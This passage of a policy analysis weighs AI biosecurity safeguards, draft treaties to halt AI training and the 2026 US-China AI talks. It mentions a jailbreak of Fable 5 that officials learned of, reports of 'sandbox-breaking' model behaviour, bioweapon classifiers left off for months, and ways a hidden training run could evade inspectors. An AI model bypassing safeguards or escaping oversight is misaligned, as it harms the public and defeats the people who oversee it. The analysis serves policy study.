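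Anthropic was also starting a programme to give vetted biologists access to the abilities it had blocked in Fable. By September it was running the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which individuals and organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.1 with looser biological safeguards. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Before this programme, Anthropic had already exempted some users from its AI Safety Level 3 classifiers.

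The public version was too strict for many researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 kept the level set in August, about 9 of every 100 original blocks would remain in Fable 5.2.

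Anthropic maintains that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before, and fewer blocks need not mean more danger if the ones removed were mistakes. But honest users notice and complain when their questions are wrongly blocked, while a dangerous answer that gets through may go unnoticed. So a company that sells to these users will feel more pressure to loosen its safeguards than to tighten them.

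Restricted access has also failed in less deliberate ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for about 11 months during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic lowered its earlier assessment as a result. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many were harmful. But the lapse shows that a safeguard can work well in tests and still provide no protection in part of a company's operations.

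A determined state could probably get further than a terrorist in bypassing Mythos 5's safeguards. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated government would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without them, for example by stealing the weights, but does not believe such governments are making this a priority. If Anthropic is wrong about their priorities, restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users may stop terrorists without stopping China or Russia, and an American halt would deny those two countries something they could otherwise steal.

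Vetting relies on credentials, institutional affiliation and a good reason for asking, but a scientist who intends harm may have all three. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters in 2001, the attacker would have qualified for this kind of programme. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September also show that expertise and a plausible purpose do not guarantee good intentions. Anthropic can at least keep monitoring the users it has vetted, which is harder for a supplier of bacterial strains to do with its customers once it has shipped a strain.

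### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

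The order cited national security but gave no details. The reason that emerged was cybersecurity, and no official publicly tied the order to biological weapons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The demonstration it reviewed used the jailbreak to find minor, already known software flaws, and the company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak.

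Late in June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

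The episode is still relevant to a halt because it shows what the American government did when it considered a model dangerous. It restricted who could use the model but did not order Anthropic to stop training. It barred foreigners first, then allowed chosen organisations back before the general public. Officials behaved as if the model was valuable and the main problem was who had access to it.

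The suspension also showed that the government could take a major product off the market within hours, without a new law. That makes a sudden American restriction on AI more plausible than one might expect from the slow debate over virus research. But export controls govern who receives a technology, so a company could keep training a model that it was not allowed to offer to foreigners, as long as it kept foreign employees away from it.

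Customers in countries friendly to the United States lost access to the models along with everyone else, though they had done nothing wrong. A ministry there that relied on an American model for outbreak monitoring would now have to consider that Washington might cut it off during an emergency. This makes L, the loss to a country without its own capability, look larger, and gives governments a reason to train models at home or use models that nobody can switch off.

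### Open models and the four-month lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no vetting programme can control who uses it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

If Epoch's estimate applied to biology, an open model would have matched Claude Opus 4 by about September 2025, and another would match Mythos 5 by about October 2026. But the estimate concerns general ability, and biology may differ. Developers can leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, though others may put some of it back. Large models also need expensive hardware, which would hinder a lone attacker more than an organised group with money to rent it.

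Restricting access may itself lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is trying to prevent others from doing this with Claude. Outside developers can't use Mythos to teach their models virology if it never answers their questions on the subject. How much this would slow them is uncertain, because their models can also learn from the scientific literature.

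Suppose a dangerous ability would help terrorists equally in each of the 24 months after it first appears, and access limits remove 90 percent of the danger until an open model has the same ability. If that takes four months, the limits remove only 15 percent of the danger over the two years (0.9 × 4 ÷ 24). If it takes a year, they remove 45 percent. The experts' estimate that safeguards might remove about nine-tenths of the added danger looks far too optimistic if the same help is free to download within months.

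In the payoff model, a state that can remove just 15 percent of the danger by restricting access should keep the capability only if it is worth more than 85 percent of R. The lag therefore seems to be a strong argument for a halt only if the halt would also stop the companies that publish their weights. If only the leading closed developers stopped, open developers would reach the same level about four months later, and the leaders would have given up their models for little more safety than access limits provide.

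If a halt covered every developer and began when a closed model crossed the trigger, the best open model would still be about four months from crossing it. The developers of open models, several of the strongest of which are Chinese, would have to stop before any of their own models had become dangerous, and they would remain behind for as long as the halt lasted.

Governments could instead let developers continue training but forbid them to publish the weights of any model above the threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed such a rule for models as skilled as a virologist. Chinese companies could still train these models and sell access to them, as Anthropic does. But businesses and researchers would lose the freedom to run the strongest models on their own computers. They include foreign users who had just learned how quickly Washington can cut them off. The American and Chinese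 governments would both have to agree to the rule, because weights published in either country are soon available everywhere. Each government could easily check whether the other's companies had published a model, but it would have more trouble telling whether someone had stolen one.

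## What draft agreements to halt AI training exempt

A government would find a halt to AI training easier to accept if it could keep the medical and biodefense work it values. Of the three main draft agreements, one makes an allowance for medicine and none has a clause on biodefense.

The most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants nobody to build superintelligent AI until people know how to control it. Earlier that year, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) reviewed the existing proposals and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which development stops only if a model proves too risky. The shortest text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial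 Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. It is not a treaty but proposes limits for governments to adopt.

| | MIRI draft | Scholefield and colleagues | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and none above 10²³ to modify an existing model | Audits above a computing threshold still to be set; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No AI that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction |
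| Permitted | Existing models, drug discovery, medical diagnosis and other narrow uses | Any model that passes its audits | Nothing listed |
| Who decides on exceptions | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | No exceptions; AI safety institutes judge each model | Not addressed |
| How others would find a secret government model | Chip registers, monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections | Chip tracking, remote monitoring and inspections | Not addressed |

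The MIRI draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ideally limit what the model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The main limit is slightly below the amount used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

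This halt would begin when the agreement took effect, regardless of how much AI could help terrorists by then. Companies could keep running models they had already trained. The authors accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. If one of those models can coach a beginner through building a mass-casualty weapon, the halt would not remove that danger.

The conditional treaty comes closer to setting a trigger for a halt. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would audit each large model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk from malicious use or loss of control, the government concerned would have to ensure that work on the model paused.

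### Medicine, biodefense and weapons laboratories

The MIRI draft protects medicine in two ways. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its technical body can also authorise training runs for medical technology, even above 10²⁴ operations, unless the United States or China objects.

Biologists would need that second provision for their largest models. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of data, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ for Evo 2, or twice the limit. Most biological tools are far smaller, but an American team that wanted to train a larger successor to Evo 2 would need an exception, and China could refuse it.

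*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, would let a council of 15 countries grant an exception by a two-thirds majority. Neither superpower could then block a medical project alone, even one it suspected of hiding weapons work, so both would probably insist on a veto.

Neither version exempts armed forces or government laboratories from the limits. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would "ideally" cover public and private models for civilian or military use, but the word "ideally" would let negotiators exclude military models. Their recommendations do not mention medicine, so it is unclear whether an institute may count a model's medical value when deciding if its risk is acceptable.

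Taken literally, the Beijing statement would restrict weapons laboratories most. It says that no AI should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and states are actors too. If a language model substantially helped a Los Alamos physicist design a warhead, that would violate the statement, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have warheads. The same sentence covers help in violating the BWC or its chemical counterpart, so the BWC's test of purpose also applies. A terrorist who copied a known agent might not be covered by the wording, since he designs nothing and has signed no treaty, though the scientists surely meant to include him.

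The scientists who signed the red lines were not trying to write treaty language. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the signatories Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the group presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Officials risk little by welcoming a statement that does not yet bind anyone. Campaigners have since taken up the idea. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, which asks governments to agree on enforceable limits.

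### Looking for a secret government model

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the MIRI draft focuses on finding them. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it in a declared facility. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

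The authors calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster that small would be nearly useless. With 1,000 H100s, it would take about 12 days. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

The draft agreements rely more on people to find smaller projects. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose research is hard to distinguish from banned research. By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

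These methods are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, but the agreement's executive council must approve it by consensus. At first the United States and China are the council's only members, so either could block an inspection of itself. In the book's version, a simple majority of the 15 members is enough. Sensitive facilities could also have more automated monitoring and open less of the site to foreign inspectors. The authors include this because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all, but they concede that other countries might consider it unfair.

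Scholefield and colleagues propose similar ways of tracking chips and suggest that inspections by an international body might arouse less suspicion on both sides. They note, however, that when auditing models, an institute may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on those developed in its own country. Chinese officials would then have to trust an American institute's word about a Pentagon model, and American officials would face the same problem with Chinese models.

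Under the IDAIS proposal, governments would register large models within their borders, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. A government could use registration to track what its companies are doing, but other countries would learn little from it about the government's own work. The threat of losing export markets would also put little pressure on an army that never intends to sell its model.

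### Exempting specialised biology models

Negotiators could halt general-purpose training but exempt models trained only on biological data. Inspectors who saw the code and data could easily tell a genome model from a chatbot, so a rival could check this exemption better than most other exemptions. A state that signed would keep its best tools for designing proteins and vaccines.

A halt with this exemption would also keep the tools most useful to a skilled attacker, and biologists would lose better versions of the general-purpose assistants they increasingly rely on. The exemption therefore suits a government that worries mainly about unskilled attackers and whose scientists can manage without a better assistant.

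### Removing dangerous data

Developers could instead keep training general-purpose models but leave out the texts that teach dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtering the training text of some of them. The automatic filter first flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge them.

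The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

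The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. A state with its own archives and data centres could train on far more than the 300 million tokens used in the attack, so filtering obstructs a terrorist more than it obstructs a rival state.

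Anthropic reported a similar experiment, also in August 2025. Filtering information about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data cut its lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, with no significant loss in general knowledge or programming. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two teams used different filters and tests.

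Neither result settles how much useful biology a model loses when its training data is filtered. The abilities O'Brien's team found intact were unrelated to the subject they had removed, whereas a vaccine designer needs abilities closely related to it. Evo 2 gives a clearer idea of the loss. Because its training data left out human viruses, it did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect those viruses' proteins, which vaccine makers need to know.

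Filters also make mistakes, because one article may describe both a treatment and a danger. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to lose less useful knowledge by steering what a model learned from flagged texts into one part of it during training, then deleting that part. In a test that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the other knowledge than filtering did. But the complete model exists until somebody deletes that part, and a rival could not easily tell whether a government had kept a copy.

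### Guarded facilities and shared vaccines

An agreement could also allow dangerous models in a few guarded facilities, where vetted staff would use them under rules like those companies already apply to biologists. Some drafts propose a single facility shared by everyone. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, and in a companion paper they proposed a multinational laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scholefield and colleagues rejected any exemption for an international institute.

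A joint US-Chinese laboratory would ease each side's fear that the other was using it for weapons, because both would work there. But Americans could not use it to learn which engineered viruses defeat American vaccines without their Chinese colleagues learning it too. A national facility would keep such findings secret, though the other country would have to guess what the facility was for.

Rivals could share what their models produce, such as vaccines, drugs and improvements to DNA screening, without sharing the models. This would reduce L, the loss to a country that stops while its rival continues. The superpowers shared a countermeasure during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to an eradication campaign led by an American. The Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon in the same years, so a government's vaccine donations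 don't show what else it is doing.

Countries would also have to agree on terms before an emergency. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them promise WHO vaccines or other help. An agreement on AI would need a similar exchange that gave each side a reason to contribute early.

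Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising incentives for countries to join a treaty. Sharing benefits can supplement any of the other arrangements but cannot replace them, because someone still has to run the models that produce those benefits, such as a model that designs vaccines.

### A halt that exempts biodefense

Suppose the United States and China consider a halt that exempts government models for biodefense. As before, the values are invented. The terrorist danger R is 10, restricted access removes 70 percent of it (s = 0.7), and the capability is worth 4 to each country (V = 4). Restricted access leaves a danger of 3, less than the benefit of 4, so neither country would accept a full halt, even if it trusted the other completely.

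Now suppose the exemption preserves half of V and adds no leaks. Each country then loses 2 from a halt but avoids a danger of 3, so both gain by signing.

The exemption also makes it harder for each country to tell whether the other is cheating. Without it, a large unapproved training run at a Chinese military medical institute would be a violation, and the Americans would only have to detect it. Because the exemption permits the run, they would also have to determine its purpose. An honest biodefense project and another project disguised as one could use the same computers, power and virologists. An American analyst who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the institute was cheating would have no reason to change that estimate after counting every chip in the building.

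The institute could break the limit by diverting a small share of its computing time. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. If the institute spent a tenth of the year training a banned general-purpose model on them, it could use about 31 times the permitted amount of computation.

Inspectors might catch this by reading the training data and repeating part of the computation. For any run that needs approval, the draft requires a country to show them all its code and data. But the data for a biodefense model could reveal gaps in the country's defences. The United States refused to take that risk with inspectors in 2001, and it would hardly be more willing to take it with Chinese officials. Even full access might not settle the matter if the exempt model is general-purpose, like the one that helped biologists plan a defence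 against a crop disease, because such a model would be useful for both purposes.

In the payoff model, this raises p, the probability that the rival continues in secret. Suppose L, the disadvantage to a state that halts while its rival continues, is 2. A state that halts then has an expected loss of p × (2 + 3), because if the rival cheats, the state suffers both the disadvantage of 2 and a loss of 3 from leaks. A state that stays out loses 1, because it faces a remaining danger of 3 but keeps an extra benefit of 2. Halting is therefore better only if p is below 0.2.

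If strict inspections kept p at 0.1, a state would expect to lose 0.5 by halting, and it would sign. But if the exemption that made the agreement attractive also raised p to 0.3, the expected loss would rise to 1.5 and the state would not sign.

### The proposers' replies

The MIRI draft avoids this problem by giving each superpower a veto over exceptions, so neither has to tolerate a project it cannot check. But the United States and China could then block each other's biodefense models. A government that wants an exemption because it distrusts its rival will not want that rival to decide whether it gets one.

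The authors also doubt that defence is reliable. They expect AI to produce some weapons that are cheap to use and too difficult to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. This is a good argument against depending on biodefence alone, but it does not show that biodefence has little value. American officials kept the smallpox virus because they feared an attack they might not be able to prevent.

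Their main reply is that much more is at stake than terrorism. They fear that AI will escape human control and cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable. A government that agreed would set R so high that no plausible medical or military benefit could outweigh it. It would also have to refuse exemptions for powerful general-purpose models, since a model that nobody can control is dangerous even in a biodefense laboratory. Their case for a halt does not depend on states gaining little from the capability, but it does require governments to share their fear. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree.

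In an essay about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI proposes a more practical incentive to join. Members would get access to supervised computing and safe applications, while outsiders would lose access to advanced chips. That might persuade a country with few chips of its own, but it offers much less to the United States, which already has the computers and would have to accept supervision of them.

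The reply most relevant to V is that current models already provide most of the medical benefit. Under the MIRI draft, hospitals and drug companies could keep using these models and adapt them with up to 10²³ operations of further training. The draft does not estimate what medicine would lose, but it lists forgone "beneficial AI capabilities" among the plan's drawbacks.

The slowness of clinical trials supports this reply. Suppose a drug takes two years to design with current AI and seven years to test. A better model that halved the design time would save only one of the nine years. Doctors and scientists have also had little time to learn what current models can do, so they could probably get more from them without anyone training new ones.

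But the largest medical gain from AI may be still to come. AI-designed drugs have so far done no better than others in phase 2 trials, where about 40 percent succeed. If a future model chose biological targets well enough to raise that rate to 60 percent, the same number of trials would yield 50 percent more successful drugs. Current models have not produced a comparable gain, and a halt might postpone one for decades.

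The reply is stronger for biodefense, because a halt that worked would also stop attackers from getting better models. Vaccine designers could then manage with the tools they have. A government that suspected its rival of training in secret would still want a better model, since its vaccines might have to stop whatever the rival could design with its own.

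## The US-China talks of 2026 on AI misuse

Campaigners and researchers wrote the draft agreements to halt AI training. The American and Chinese governments held separate talks on AI in 2026. On the American side, these began with the fear that terrorists might get hold of the most capable models, which the case for a halt also relies on. By the end of November the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to American officials, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had announced a limit on training or a joint rule on who may use a model.

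### What the experts had proposed

Experts from both countries had discussed the subject for years in "Track II" talks, unofficial meetings where participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue, on AI and national security, since October 2019. Apparently before the 2026 summits, four of its members wrote essays on whether the two countries could cooperate to stop non-state actors from misusing AI.

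Kyle Chan made three proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*. American and Chinese models could follow common rules on which requests to refuse, so that a terrorist could not simply switch to the less strict country's models. The governments could share information about people who had tried to misuse AI. They could also open a hotline, in case a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's work.

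All of this leaves each government free to train whatever models it likes. Zheng Lefeng, one of two Chinese contributors, defends that freedom as a principle, writing that the objective is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, "not to constrain each other's AI development". Zheng thinks terrorism is an easier subject for the two countries than military or economic affairs, because cooperation depends less on "mutual restraint on national AI development" than on a shared wish to stop third parties.

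Advocates of a halt expect fear of terrorists to persuade rivals to stop. Zheng expects the same fear to produce an agreement because neither side would have to stop. The essay's historical model is the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with its guarded materials, export controls and general agreement that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. The recognised nuclear powers kept their own arsenals under that system. Zheng accepts that governments cannot simply copy it, since advanced AI is cheap, commercial and already widespread, and wants the two countries to bring in others through the United Nations. (Resolution 1540 already obliges states to keep the weapons themselves from such groups.)

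The other contributors were more cautious. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, warned that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier. He doubted that sharing information and safety standards would be enough if the major powers were using the same technologies against each other. Qi Haotian, the second Chinese contributor, recommended small practical steps that could build trust before anyone attempted a broad agreement, such as similar safeguards in both countries on AI answers about chemistry and biology.

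The most specific proposals on biology are in NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which followed a separate series of Track II talks. CACDA, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, is formally non-governmental but close to the Chinese government. The two organisations called for countries to make cooperation against non-state misuse of biology a priority, to require screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers, and to build safeguards into AI tools for biology. They also wanted experts to develop common standards for overseeing dual-use research, but they did not ask anyone to slow AI development.

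They did ask for complete restraint on one subject, "mirror life": organisms that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, and that immune systems might fail to recognise. The statement reaffirms that such organisms should "never be created", by governments or anyone else.

Mirror life fits the claim that states readily give up what they do not want. The danger would be shared, and no government is known to want such an organism. But the experts could not commit their governments, and governments would give up nothing today by renouncing mirror life, because nobody has yet made it. A halt to AI training, by contrast, would require both governments to forgo future models that they openly want.

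### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead".

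Officials were most immediately worried about computer security. Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and they feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt financial markets, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems. Bessent's remarks are therefore good evidence that the American government wanted to keep powerful models from terrorists, but weaker evidence about biological weapons.

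The official American summary of the summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and Iran but does not mention the protocol or AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

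On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out American export controls on chips, the main AI dispute between the two countries. Four days later, Trump and Xi accepted the idea of a communication channel. They also established what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Its stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026).

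Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. If a Chinese company discovered that a customer had been using its model to plan a biological attack in China, Chinese officials might consider this a domestic police matter. If somebody stole the weights of an American model, the theft would endanger both countries, but reporting it would reveal a weakness to a rival. Without a definition, each government can decide for itself what to report.

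China's published account of the Washington summit uses broader terms. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) says that Xi wanted the two sides to continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the leaders had agreed to do both. "Misuse and abuse" could cover terrorism, but also fraud, false news or an American cyberattack.

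On 10 November Bessent said he expected that in Shenzhen the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

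Xi and Trump met on 19 November. The report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, but it concerns their relationship as a whole.

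On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, which he said might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

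| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed; Xi wanted it to continue |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; "incident" undefined | Absent from Xi's published remarks on AI |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it before Shenzhen; no result announced | Absent from Xinhua's Shenzhen report |
| People in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | A general call for human control of AI |
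| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's announcement, without details | Absent from Xinhua's Shenzhen report |
| Terrorists | Bessent's concern in May; absent from the September announcement on AI | "Misuse and abuse", by unnamed people |
| Slower or halted training | No commitment | No commitment |

The governments adopted something close to Chan's hotline and discussed rules like the common ones he proposed, but they announced nothing like his exchange of information about dangerous users. They did not achieve even Zheng's modest aim of restricting what non-state actors can access.

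To meet it, the two countries would have to deal with open-weight models. But none of the announcements proposed a limit on publishing them, and in July Bessent wrote that the American government supports open-source AI. Güldoğan (2026) reports in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* that Bessent's complaint was about Chinese companies secretly copying American models through distillation, and that he threatened sanctions over it.

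The military understanding restricts how armed forces may use AI in an operation, but it does not restrict weapons research either. A laboratory could use a model to design a weapon and still comply, as long as a person later ordered the attack.

### Why Washington would not slow down

Bessent gave his clearest reason for continuing after the Shenzhen summit. He said in an interview that dangerous foreign models were "predominantly Chinese" and that the best defence was "for our labs to continue at the frontier". Frudd (2026) quotes the interview at length in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Bessent exaggerated when he attributed "any" AI-based attack to Chinese models, since Anthropic had disclosed in September that people had misused its American model for cyberattacks.

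His argument works best for the cyberattacks he was discussing. A company with a better model than its attackers have can find flaws in its software first and repair them within days or weeks. A lead in AI helps less against a new disease, because people still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of others. The best closed models are roughly four months ahead of open ones, which is enough time to repair a great deal of software but not to develop and distribute most vaccines.

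The argument also assumes that Chinese developers will keep improving their models no matter what the United States does, which makes it a good reason not to halt unilaterally. If both sides obeyed a joint halt, Chinese models would stop improving too, and American laboratories would have less need to stay ahead of them. Bessent would presumably reply that existing Chinese models are already dangerous, or that China would cheat, but the reports of his interview include neither argument.

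A joint halt might even appeal to a government that believes it is ahead, because it would preserve the lead. In June Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If only the lead mattered, American officials should have proposed a halt and Chinese officials should have refused. American officials' lack of interest suggests that they either wanted further progress for its own sake or doubted that anyone could enforce a halt.

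Other remarks support the first possibility. In Beijing, Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation" and hoped to combine as much of it as possible with the highest level of safety. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Frudd, Trump said after Shenzhen that he favoured "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also remarked that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Both men were speaking broadly about wealth and power, and neither mentioned biodefense or weapons in these remarks.

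Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". A halt with international inspectors would be the kind of arrangement he was rejecting. Unlike Bessent's argument, this objection was one of principle and would apply even if China kept its word.

### China's objections

In his published remarks in Washington and Shenzhen, Xi neither offered nor refused to slow AI development. China's official objections are mostly to limits that one country places on another. In Washington, Xi said the two powers should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", directly addressing the security dilemma between them. The foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American chip rules of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*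 (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists. Evidently neither Beijing nor Bessent saw a contradiction between preventing terrorism and continuing to develop AI.

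Qi's essay gives the fullest economic argument, although Qi was not speaking for the government. Qi argues that AI supports growth and public services, and that broad restrictions could raise barriers for countries that began developing it later. Qi therefore wants to restrict clearly defined dangerous uses and leave ordinary development unrestricted. A country with few doctors might gain more from a better medical model than a rich country would, so a worldwide halt could harm it more. China also has a commercial interest in this argument. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

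Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. According to Asia Times, they thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway. They predicted that more controls would only make Chinese companies self-sufficient. These views were not official policy, but Washington did tighten its controls with the new rules of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit.

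Objecting to American chip controls is different from objecting to a halt that binds both countries. But the leading draft treaty for a halt depends on registering and monitoring chips, so officials who already regard American chip policy as a way of holding China back would be slow to trust it.

### What explains the absence of a halt?

The two governments discussed the danger from terrorists but kept their models, and there are several possible reasons. They may be competing for economic advantage, or distrust each other too much to stop. They may doubt that the danger to the public is large, or intend to go further once the first arrangements work. A critic of the claim that states lose little by halting might argue that the governments secretly want the weapons-related capabilities for themselves, but the talks don't prove this.

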